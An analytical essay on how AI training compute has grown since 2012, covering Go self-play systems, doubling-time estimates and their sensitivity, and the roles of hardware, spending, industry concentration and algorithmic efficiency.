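Facebook repeated the result on ordinary GPUs with its program ELF OpenGo. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 V100s for self-play and eight to update the network. Their 20-block network played about 20 million games in 16 days and became superhuman after nine days. The evidence for its strength is indirect. An earlier prototype had beaten four leading professionals 20–0, and the final network was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

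The hardware is known, so both estimation methods apply. At 200 moves per game, counting operations gives about 1,260 petaflop/s-days. By chip time:

2,000 GPUs × 125 TFLOP/s × 16 days × 0.33 ≈ 1,320 petaflop/s-days

The agreement depends on guesses about game length and utilisation, but it supports the order of magnitude. Under the same assumptions, the three-day AlphaGo Zero run took about 310 petaflop/s-days.

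KataGo, a later program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on an average of about 27 V100s. At 33% utilisation, that is about 21 petaflop/s-days, close to OpenAI's lower estimate for Zoph and Le's architecture search. Wu calculated that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's self-play computation.

KataGo played 4.2 million games, about a fifth as many as ELF OpenGo. After the first two days, it searched up to 1,000 positions on a quarter of its moves and up to 200 on the rest, an average of about 400 compared with ELF OpenGo's 1,600. Quick moves allowed more games, which improved its estimates of who was winning because each game provides only one result to learn from. But a short search rarely improves on the network's own choice, so KataGo learned moves only from the long searches. It also began with a 6-block network and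 switched to 20 blocks after a week.

Wu repeated the first two days of training once without each of the main techniques. The table shows how much longer each run took to reach the same strength.

| Technique removed | Training time |
|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37× |
| Forcing extra tries of unusual moves, then removing the wasted ones from the training data | 1.25× |
| Giving the network information from the whole board in its middle layers | 1.60× |
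| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |

These factors multiply to a speedup of about 9, much less than 50. Wu suspected that several techniques would have helped more in longer runs, and attributed some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. The last two rows, the only ones clearly specific to Go, multiply to about 2.6, so knowledge of Go explains only part of the gain.

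The robotics researcher Eric Jang gave a similar overall figure, a 40-fold reduction, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as the closest practical model for efficient training, but notes that the best balance between playing more games and searching more deeply may differ in chess.

KataGo's success suggests that AlphaGo Zero's method used far more compute than a superhuman Go program required. It does not show how much compute it would take to match the 40-day version, which DeepMind never released for testing. Despite the greater efficiency, KataGo's own training kept growing. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its later, even stronger networks had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 V100 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as in the original run.

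## Doubling times, and other ways to divide the same history

Between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, training compute grew about 300,000-fold. That is 18 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. OpenAI fitted a line to 15 systems and got a doubling time of 3.4 months. Later studies give doubling times from 3 months to more than 2 years, mainly because they include different systems and cover different years.

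### Fitting a doubling time

If compute doubles at a steady rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of each system's compute C against its publication date t, in years, and fit the line

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

The slope b is the number of powers of ten gained per year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 / b, or about 3.6/b, so tenfold growth each year means a doubling every 3.6 months. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

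b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where yᵢ is the logarithm of system i's compute, and t̄ and ȳ are averages over all systems. The factor (tᵢ − t̄) gives systems near either end of the period much more influence than those near the middle.

An outlier changes a fitted doubling time most when it falls near the start or end of the period. If five systems appear one year apart, each using four times as much compute as the one before, the doubling time is 6 months. If the last system instead uses 100 times as much compute as the pattern predicts, the fitted doubling time falls to 3.6 months. If the first system is the outlier, it rises to 18 months, and if the middle one is, it stays at 6 months. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than anything before it and came near the end of OpenAI's period.

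OpenAI first published its doubling time as 3.5 months and later changed it to 3.4. The change hardly matters, since the two figures correspond to 10.8-fold and 11.5-fold growth per year. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, along with a chart caption that gives the fitted value as 3.43 months. OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The first version used a doubling time of 18 months, and the later one used two years.

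### The four periods on OpenAI's own estimates

The table lists OpenAI's estimates in order of publication. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. The table leaves out GoogLeNet, AlphaZero and a program that played the computer game Dota, because OpenAI plotted these without giving a number. The value for AlphaGo Zero is implied by the 300,000-fold increase.

| System | Published | Petaflop/s-days |
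|---|---|---|
| Dropout | June 2012 | 0.0021 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0054 |
| Zeiler and Fergus | November 2013 | 0.0062 |
| DQN | December 2013 | 0.000027 |
| VGG | September 2014 | 0.098 |
| Sequence-to-sequence translation | September 2014 | 0.085 |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | December 2015 | 0.117 |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 79 |
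| Xception | October 2016 | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 22 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | about 1,700 |

These estimates rise in steps. VGG and ResNet appeared 15 months apart and both used about 0.1 petaflop/s-days. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have grown 21-fold in that time, but even Deep Speech 2 used only three times as much as VGG. In autumn 2016, three systems that used between 17 and 260 times as much compute as Deep Speech 2 appeared within six weeks. The next step came a year later with AlphaGo Zero.

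The flat stretch fits OpenAI's explanation that data parallelism brought diminishing returns between 2014 and 2016. But OpenAI gave a range of 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days for those years, and none of its examples from before autumn 2016 used more than 0.30. Xception used 5, but it came out late enough to belong to the fourth period.

Epoch AI's larger list fills part of this gap. It gives 3.5 petaflop/s-days for the language model SNM-skip (December 2014), 4.4 for AlphaGo Fan (October 2015), and 1.2 for the image-recognition network Inception v3 (December 2015). OpenAI's range for 2014 to 2016 was therefore about right, but the sharp jump in autumn 2016 depends partly on which systems OpenAI chose to plot.

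The same 12 estimates show how sensitive the doubling time is. Each row of this table makes one more change to the data before fitting the line again:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 systems | 3.3 months | 12.6-fold |
| Leave out AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 months | 9.6-fold |
| Count only the published experiment for Google's translation system (2.5 instead of 79) | 4.1 months | 7.6-fold |
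| Leave out DQN | 4.7 months | 5.8-fold |

Each change has a reason. AlphaGo Zero's total consists almost entirely of self-play, the translation figure includes a guessed multiplier, and DQN used far less compute than other well-known systems of its time. Together, the changes cut the yearly growth rate by more than half. Compute still grew much faster than Moore's law in every version, but 12 or 15 systems are too few to distinguish a doubling time of 3.4 months from one of 4 or 5.

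### From 1959 to 2012

In 2019 OpenAI extended its chart back to the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. The additions also included NETtalk (which learned to pronounce English text), the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and Cireşan and colleagues' 2010 digit recogniser. From 1959 to 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that rate, the 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have taken 36 years.

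The older estimates are less certain because computer designs varied and many papers left out hardware details. OpenAI therefore aimed only to get the order of magnitude right for older systems, but to be within a factor of 2 to 3 for later ones. A given error changes the doubling time less over a longer period. Doubling every two years for 53 years gives 26.5 doublings. If the estimate at one end were wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time would be 21 or 27 months instead of 24.

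Histories of AI often describe a series of booms and "winters", when funding and interest fell. OpenAI found little sign of these in its compute data. But the data cover only systems that learn, and much of the investment in the earlier period went into expert systems, which apply rules written by people. A boom or collapse in expert systems would not have appeared in the data.

OpenAI originally divided the history into four periods according to how researchers used hardware. Its addendum divided the same history into two eras, before and after 2012, according to how fast compute grew. The growth rate clearly changed in 2012, but the later boundaries between the four periods, at 2014 and 2016, mark changes in engineering, and the growth rate need not have changed at either.

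### Three eras and 123 systems

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. The researchers relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to be cited.

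They divided the history into three eras, and the last contains two trends. The number of systems is the number used in each fit.

| Trend | Years | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, regular-scale systems | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale systems | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

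The researchers computed the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples from their data, multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, and fitted a line to each sample. The intervals therefore reflect both errors in the estimates and the small number of systems, but not bias in how the researchers selected the systems.

The large-scale trend begins with AlphaGo in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues argued that large companies had started to spend much more on a few projects than the earlier trend predicted. But they picked out the large-scale systems by eye and only afterwards found a rule that reproduced their choice. Under that rule, a system was large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems from around the same time.

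The growth rate does not depend much on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 expanded the group from 20 systems to 32 and raised the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. (The first figure differs from the 9.9 months in the table because the paper's analyses use slightly different sets of systems.)

This stability is weak evidence that large-scale systems were a separate group, because any threshold splits a single, widely scattered group into two. If the logarithms followed a bell curve around one trend, about 22% of systems would be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average. That would be about 18 of the 79 systems from 2016 to 2022, close to the 19 that the researchers classified as large-scale.

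The two groups were also converging. According to the fitted lines, large-scale systems used more than a thousand times as much compute as the others in late 2015, but only about 40 times as much in early 2022. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

### 2010 or 2012

OpenAI dated the start of the modern era to 2012, the year of AlexNet, while Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010. They cited earlier GPU training, the change of opinion among speech researchers, and the size, depth and results of earlier networks. Cireşan and colleagues had trained networks with up to nine hidden layers before AlexNet, which had eight layers in total. In 2010 a recurrent network by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues beat all its competitors on a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

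These examples show that AlexNet had predecessors, but they reveal little about when compute began to grow faster. The compute data cannot settle the date either, because the slope changes without a visible jump. The doubling time for all later systems is 5.6 months if the faster era starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012. The same shift changes the doubling time for the preceding era only from 21.3 to 19.6 months.

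The choice therefore depends on what the date is meant to mark. OpenAI divided the history by how most researchers trained their networks, and 2012 is the better date for that division because GPUs became common only after AlexNet's win.

### OpenAI's years with twice as many systems

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a line to systems from the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017. They used 31 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's small sample therefore does not explain why its growth rate was so high. The doubling time was 4.5 months for the 24 regular-scale systems and 3.0 months for the seven large-scale ones, the first of which appeared in 2015.

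Training compute doubled every 3.7 months from 2012 to 2017 and every 4.5 months across the 62 systems from AlphaZero onwards. Both are faster than the 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022 as a whole, because the second fitted line starts below the end of the first. The first reaches 10²¹ FLOP at the end of 2017, and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, a drop by a factor of 20. A single line through all the data averages over this drop, so its longer doubling time makes growth after 2017 look slower than it was.

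Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference from OpenAI's result. Growth may have followed a single trend that slowed after 2017, or OpenAI may have mixed two groups of systems, so that the new large-scale ones made growth look faster than it was within either group. They preferred the second explanation, but their own figures only partly support it. Even without the large-scale systems, compute doubled every 4.5 months over the period OpenAI studied, and the interval of 3.2 to 7.8 months includes OpenAI's figure of 3.4.

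The effect of individual systems is clearest among record-setters, which used more compute than any system before them. From 2016 to 2022 there were seven, with a doubling time of 8.5 months and an interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months. Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raised the number to nine, because AlphaGo Zero had held the record for so long that other large systems did not qualify. It also cut the doubling time to 7.5 months, and the line fitted the points much better.

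### GPT-3 and the pause after AlphaGo Zero

In 2018, OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would end soon. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Compute for the largest training runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

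Lyzhov was right that the largest runs had fallen far below OpenAI's trend line. But this comparison does not show that growth had stopped across the field, because training compute for the wider set of systems in Sevilla and colleagues' data doubled every 4.5 months over roughly the same years.

The 1.5-fold figure also depends on counting the compute used for self-play. Epoch AI's list now puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 7.5 petaflop/s-days. The list includes no explanation, but this is the amount needed for the network updates alone. By that count, GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and the largest run in the list up to May 2018 is instead ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition network, at 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Two years later, GPT-3 used 36 times as much as ResNeXt-101. That is about five doublings, whereas a 1.5-fold increase is less than one.

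Leaving out self-play also changes OpenAI's original result. The doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero becomes 5.8 months, but AlphaGo Zero is then no longer the largest run of 2017 or earlier. From AlexNet to Zoph and Le's architecture search, the doubling time is 4.1 months, so some of the fast growth before 2018 remains even without self-play.

A run of the size Lyzhov described eventually took place. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December, used about 160 times as much. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest runs would have used far more by then.

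### Growth since 2018

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* used three times as many estimates as in 2022 and replaced the large-scale category with a simpler one. A system counts as a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This definition doesn't require judging by eye which systems belong, and one extreme system can fill only one of the ten places.

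From 2010 to May 2024, the compute used to train frontier models grew 5.3-fold per year, and that for all notable models grew 4.1-fold. Epoch AI tested whether a line with one break fitted the data better than a straight line, using a score that rewards a close fit but penalises complexity. A break did not reliably improve the score for notable models, but it improved the score for frontier models in every bootstrap sample. The most likely date for that break was around 2018, just after the last of OpenAI's four periods, with growth of 4.2-fold per year afterwards. Because Epoch AI allowed only one break, it did not test the boundaries at 2014 and 2016.

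That result leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI said "single-handedly warp the trend". Including them lowers growth after the break to 3.3-fold per year. They make growth look faster in the period before 2018, because they fall at its end, and slower in the later period, because they fall near its beginning.

Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold per year from the Transformer's publication in June 2017 until May 2024, because these models started with far less compute than the largest systems in other fields. They caught up around 2020, about the time of GPT-3. Growth for the ten largest language models then slowed to about 5-fold per year, close to the rate for frontier models in general.

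Epoch AI checked these rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. At 4-fold growth per year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used about 10²⁵ FLOP in training, and at 5-fold growth, 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. This test was easier than a real forecast, because both rates came from data that included the later models. Data up to June 2020 gave annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Projected to March 2023, those rates give 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost a factor of nine apart.

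Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold per year since 2020 (90% interval: 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. Of the models it lists, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used the most compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

Grok 4 used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet, which is 30 doublings in less than 13 years, or one every 5.1 months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months for that whole time, a run in July 2025 would have used about 35,000 times as much as Grok 4.

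## What drove the growth: chips, parallelism or money

Training compute grew much faster after 2012 than chips improved, so researchers must have used more chips, run them for longer, or both. OpenAI's chip-time estimates multiply the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time, so an increase between two runs can be broken down into changes in those three factors.

### One increase and its factors

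AlexNet trained for 5.5 days on 2 GPUs rated at 1.58 TFLOP/s. For Zoph and Le's architecture search, OpenAI assumed 28 days on 800 GPUs rated at 4.2 TFLOP/s:

(800 ÷ 2) × (4.2 ÷ 1.58) × (28 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 400 × 2.7 × 5.1 ≈ 5,400

The factors multiply, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth. The number of chips accounts for 70%, duration for 19% and chip speed for 11%.

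If the search took 14 days, as White and colleagues wrote, the duration factor falls to 2.5 and the total to 2,700. The number of chips then accounts for 76%. OpenAI's operation counts give a total of about 4,100 instead of 5,400, which would mean the search used its chips about a quarter less efficiently than AlexNet did. Neither correction changes the order of the factors much.

The search is an extreme case, since its 800 GPUs trained separate networks. The table makes the same comparison for other runs.

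| Run compared with AlexNet | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system, published experiment | 48× | 5.4× | 1.6× | 420× |
| Xception | 30× | 5.4× | 5.5× | 880× |
| Architecture search | 400× | 2.7× | 5.1× | 5,400× |
| AlphaZero, Go self-play | 2,500× | 58× | 0.26× | 37,000× |

For Xception, a single network, the number of chips accounts for half of the growth, and speed and duration for a quarter each. The table counts each K80 as one chip, but it contains two, and counting them separately would move a factor of two from speed to number. Chip speed contributed most to AlphaZero, the only run in the table that used chips built for neural networks. The factor of 58 is a high estimate because it compares the TPU's 8-bit arithmetic with AlexNet's 32-bit arithmetic. AlphaGo Zero's increase cannot be split this way because DeepMind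 did not report how many chips it used to play the training games.

### The same factors since 2018

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for 63 models published since 2018, all among the ten largest when they came out. The table compares these trends with the yearly growth from AlexNet to the architecture search.

| Growth per year | 2012 to 2016 | Since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 4.2× | 1.7× |
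| Speed per chip | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| Duration | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Training compute | 7.9× | 4.2× |

The factors in the last column multiply to less than 4.2 because Epoch AI did not have every figure for every model. Chip speed and duration grew at similar rates in both periods, so the slowdown comes from slower growth in the number of chips. The first column depends on only two runs. Ending it with Xception would lower the growth in chip numbers to 2.3-fold per year, which is still faster than the later rate.

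Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that developers could at first expand small GPU clusters quickly, but runs above about 10²² FLOP (116 petaflop/s-days) required large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

Training time also has a limit, because a very long run misses out on the better chips and algorithms available to a developer who starts later. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects the largest language models to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute could keep growing at the same rate only if developers added chips faster.

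### New methods or more hardware

OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to run more chips at once and accepted the cost. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, called this "totally backwards". In Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, he argued that researchers like bigger toys and use whatever they can get. In his view, OpenAI's chart showed only that more hardware had become available to them.

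OpenAI's explanation that the hardware was available before anyone knew how to use it well fits single networks better than Howard's does. Several groups before 2016 did not use all the GPUs they had, as they would have if Howard were entirely right. Paine and colleagues had a supercomputer with more than 4,000 GPU nodes, but AlexNet learned poorly on 16 or 32. Baidu could run Deep Speech 2 on 128 GPUs but chose 8 or 16 because larger batches gave worse results.

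Howard's explanation fits architecture search better. The idea was decades old, and training separate networks on separate GPUs required no new form of parallelism. The change was that Google could now give one project 800 GPUs. In 2018, ENAS produced its results on a single GPU, which suggests that the earlier search used so many because they were available, not because the task required them.

Self-play in Go supports both explanations. Thousands of chips were useful only because expert iteration turned self-play into good training data, but KataGo later needed about a fiftieth as much self-play computation as ELF OpenGo.

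Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's data describe only the best-funded projects. The data are of little use for explaining progress if it depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher. He also drew the pessimistic conclusion that if compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had contributed less to progress than they thought.

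### The hardware lottery

Hardware may also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main example is deep learning. Researchers had combined backpropagation with convolutional networks by 1989, but deep networks became widely accepted only decades later. Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which were slow at large matrix multiplications because all data had to pass through a narrow channel to memory. GPUs removed this obstacle by accident, since they were designed for graphics.

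As evidence, Hooker compares the 16,000 CPU cores Google used in 2012 with a system of four GPUs that did the same task a year later. The Stanford group that built the GPU system actually used twelve, four in each of three servers, but that is still far less hardware than Google's thousand machines.

Hardware explains the timing less well. Steinkraus and colleagues trained a network on a GPU in 2005, and CUDA made this much easier from 2007, yet few groups adopted GPUs until AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Besides suitable hardware, the Toronto group needed ImageNet's labelled photographs, and other researchers needed a result that convinced them.

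The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that hardware influences the design of networks. Coates and colleagues arranged their neurons in blocks to suit GPUs, and Google's translation team had only one layer process sentences in both directions to keep its GPUs busy. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a proposed alternative to ordinary convolutional networks, which runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

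Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The argument is also more about the direction of research than the amount of compute. It can help explain why neural networks benefited from GPUs, but not why one project used two GPUs and another used 800.

### Company budgets

Sevilla and colleagues wrote that large companies "presumably" broke the earlier trend in 2015 and 2016 because they had bigger budgets. They cited estimated costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game *StarCraft II*) and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They called these figures rough and said they could not tell, without inside knowledge, whether such projects were exceptional or continued an existing trend.

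The cost estimates are hard to reconcile. By Lyzhov's count, GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the price of compute would have had to fall about elevenfold in less than three years. With the lower estimate of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would have had to fall only about threefold.

Judging by hardware prices, higher spending on hardware accounts for roughly 55% to 70% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. Cheaper computing and longer runs account for the rest. AlexNet's two cards had cost about $500 each when they came out. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing "single digit millions of dollars", or 1,000 to 9,000 times as much, while compute had grown 300,000-fold. The estimate is rough because OpenAI gave only a range and the figure for AlexNet leaves out the computer that held the cards.

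In later data, spending accounts for a similar share of the growth, about 70%. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the ten leading systems grew 2.5-fold per year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost an estimated $7 billion. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of individual training runs had grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016.

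Money and parallelism are largely complementary explanations, because buying more chips increases the compute of a training run only if researchers can use them together, and a new parallel method needs someone to pay for the chips. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which better AI systems attract investment, which pays for larger computers. In 2012 the results came first. AlexNet ran on two video-game cards, and large companies took an interest afterwards.

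### The move into industry

Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who created AlexNet, founded DNNresearch in 2012. Google bought the company in March 2013, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. Neither side disclosed the price. Google had recently given Hinton's research group $600,000, according to the university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*.

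In January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) put the reported price at $400 million to $500 million. DeepMind had no commercial product and about 50 employees, so that price came to roughly $8 million to $10 million per employee.

When Google bought DeepMind, the laboratory's best-known work was DQN, an Atari-playing program trained with 0.000027 petaflop/s-days of compute. Less than four years later, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with about 60 million times as much. The two programs used different methods, so the purchase does not explain the whole increase. But a start-up of 50 people could hardly have obtained thousands of TPUs, which Google made but did not sell.

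OpenAI's chart follows the same pattern. Its early entries include work from Toronto, New York University and Oxford, but after VGG in September 2014, every large run whose compute OpenAI calculated came from a company.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured this shift in 650 notable models. Among models in the top quarter by compute for their time, the share produced by university laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers produced about 81% of these models in 2022.

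They also examined the hardware in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting, and found that groups with company researchers used hardware five times as powerful, on average, as other groups did. They attributed the gap partly to money, but also to companies' data centres and to their engineers, who could run large clusters. Another reason was that university researchers worked on a wider range of questions, many of which did not need much compute.

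Differences among individuals were even larger. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, a 2023 survey of language-technology researchers, 62% of the 229 people who answered a question about hardware had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people each had access to more than 100, and their combined GPUs made up 86% of all those reported.

The gap has continued to widen. Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned less than 40% of AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, but companies publish less about their systems than governments do, so the true shift may be larger. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from universities. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic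 AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, the same number the Oxford group used for VGG in 2014. Each GPU had become much faster, but the largest companies were now using tens of thousands.

### Important results from small runs

Many of the period's most influential ideas needed little compute. OpenAI listed six in an appendix:

| Result | Date | What it introduced | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
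| Word2Vec | October 2013 | Lists of numbers that represent words | Under 0.00045 |
| Variational autoencoders | December 2013 | Networks that generate new examples from a compressed code | Under 0.0000055 |
| GANs | June 2014 | A network that generates images, trained against one that tries to spot fakes | Under 0.006 |
| Learning to Align and Translate | September 2014 | Attention, which lets a translation network focus on the relevant words | 0.018 |
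| Adam | December 2014 | A training method that adjusts the step for each weight | Under 0.0007 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | A network design based on attention | 0.089 |

Training the Transformer took about a 250th of the compute that Zoph and Le's search had used seven months earlier. These figures are less certain than OpenAI's main estimates, and they leave out failed attempts. But even a hundred trial runs as large as the final one would have used only 9 petaflop/s-days.

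OpenAI's chart therefore tracks the compute used in the largest experiments and misses many of the ideas that made later ones possible. Testing these ideas took little compute, but much of their value appeared only with far more. Language-model developers later used the Transformer, usually trained with Adam, in some of the largest runs ever made.

### Reaching the same accuracy with less compute

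Better methods also reduced the compute needed for a given result. Hernandez and Brown trained image-recognition networks from different years until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

They divided each gain into fewer passes through the training data and less arithmetic per pass:

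| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as much arithmetic per epoch as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it needed less in total. EfficientNet matched AlexNet's 90-epoch result after about four epochs.

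The 44-fold gain depends on where AlexNet's training ends. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and stopping there would lower the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rates fall smoothly instead of in steps, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

Efficiency gains multiply the effect of growth in compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest experiments of 2018 had 7.5 million times as much "effective" compute as those of 2012, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in actual compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for only about a fifth of the total. The estimate assumes that a gain measured on AlexNet's task applies to much larger runs on other tasks.

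*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for language models. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

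Most of the historical gain in efficiency seems to come from changes that help more at larger scale. In the researchers' experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended this trend to 2023 and added the gain from a better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and this better balance account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figure is uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million parameters and training runs in 2023 used far more compute.

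If the trend holds, growing compute accounts for part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms. Companies that could afford the largest training runs gained the most from the Transformer, even though it cost little to invent.
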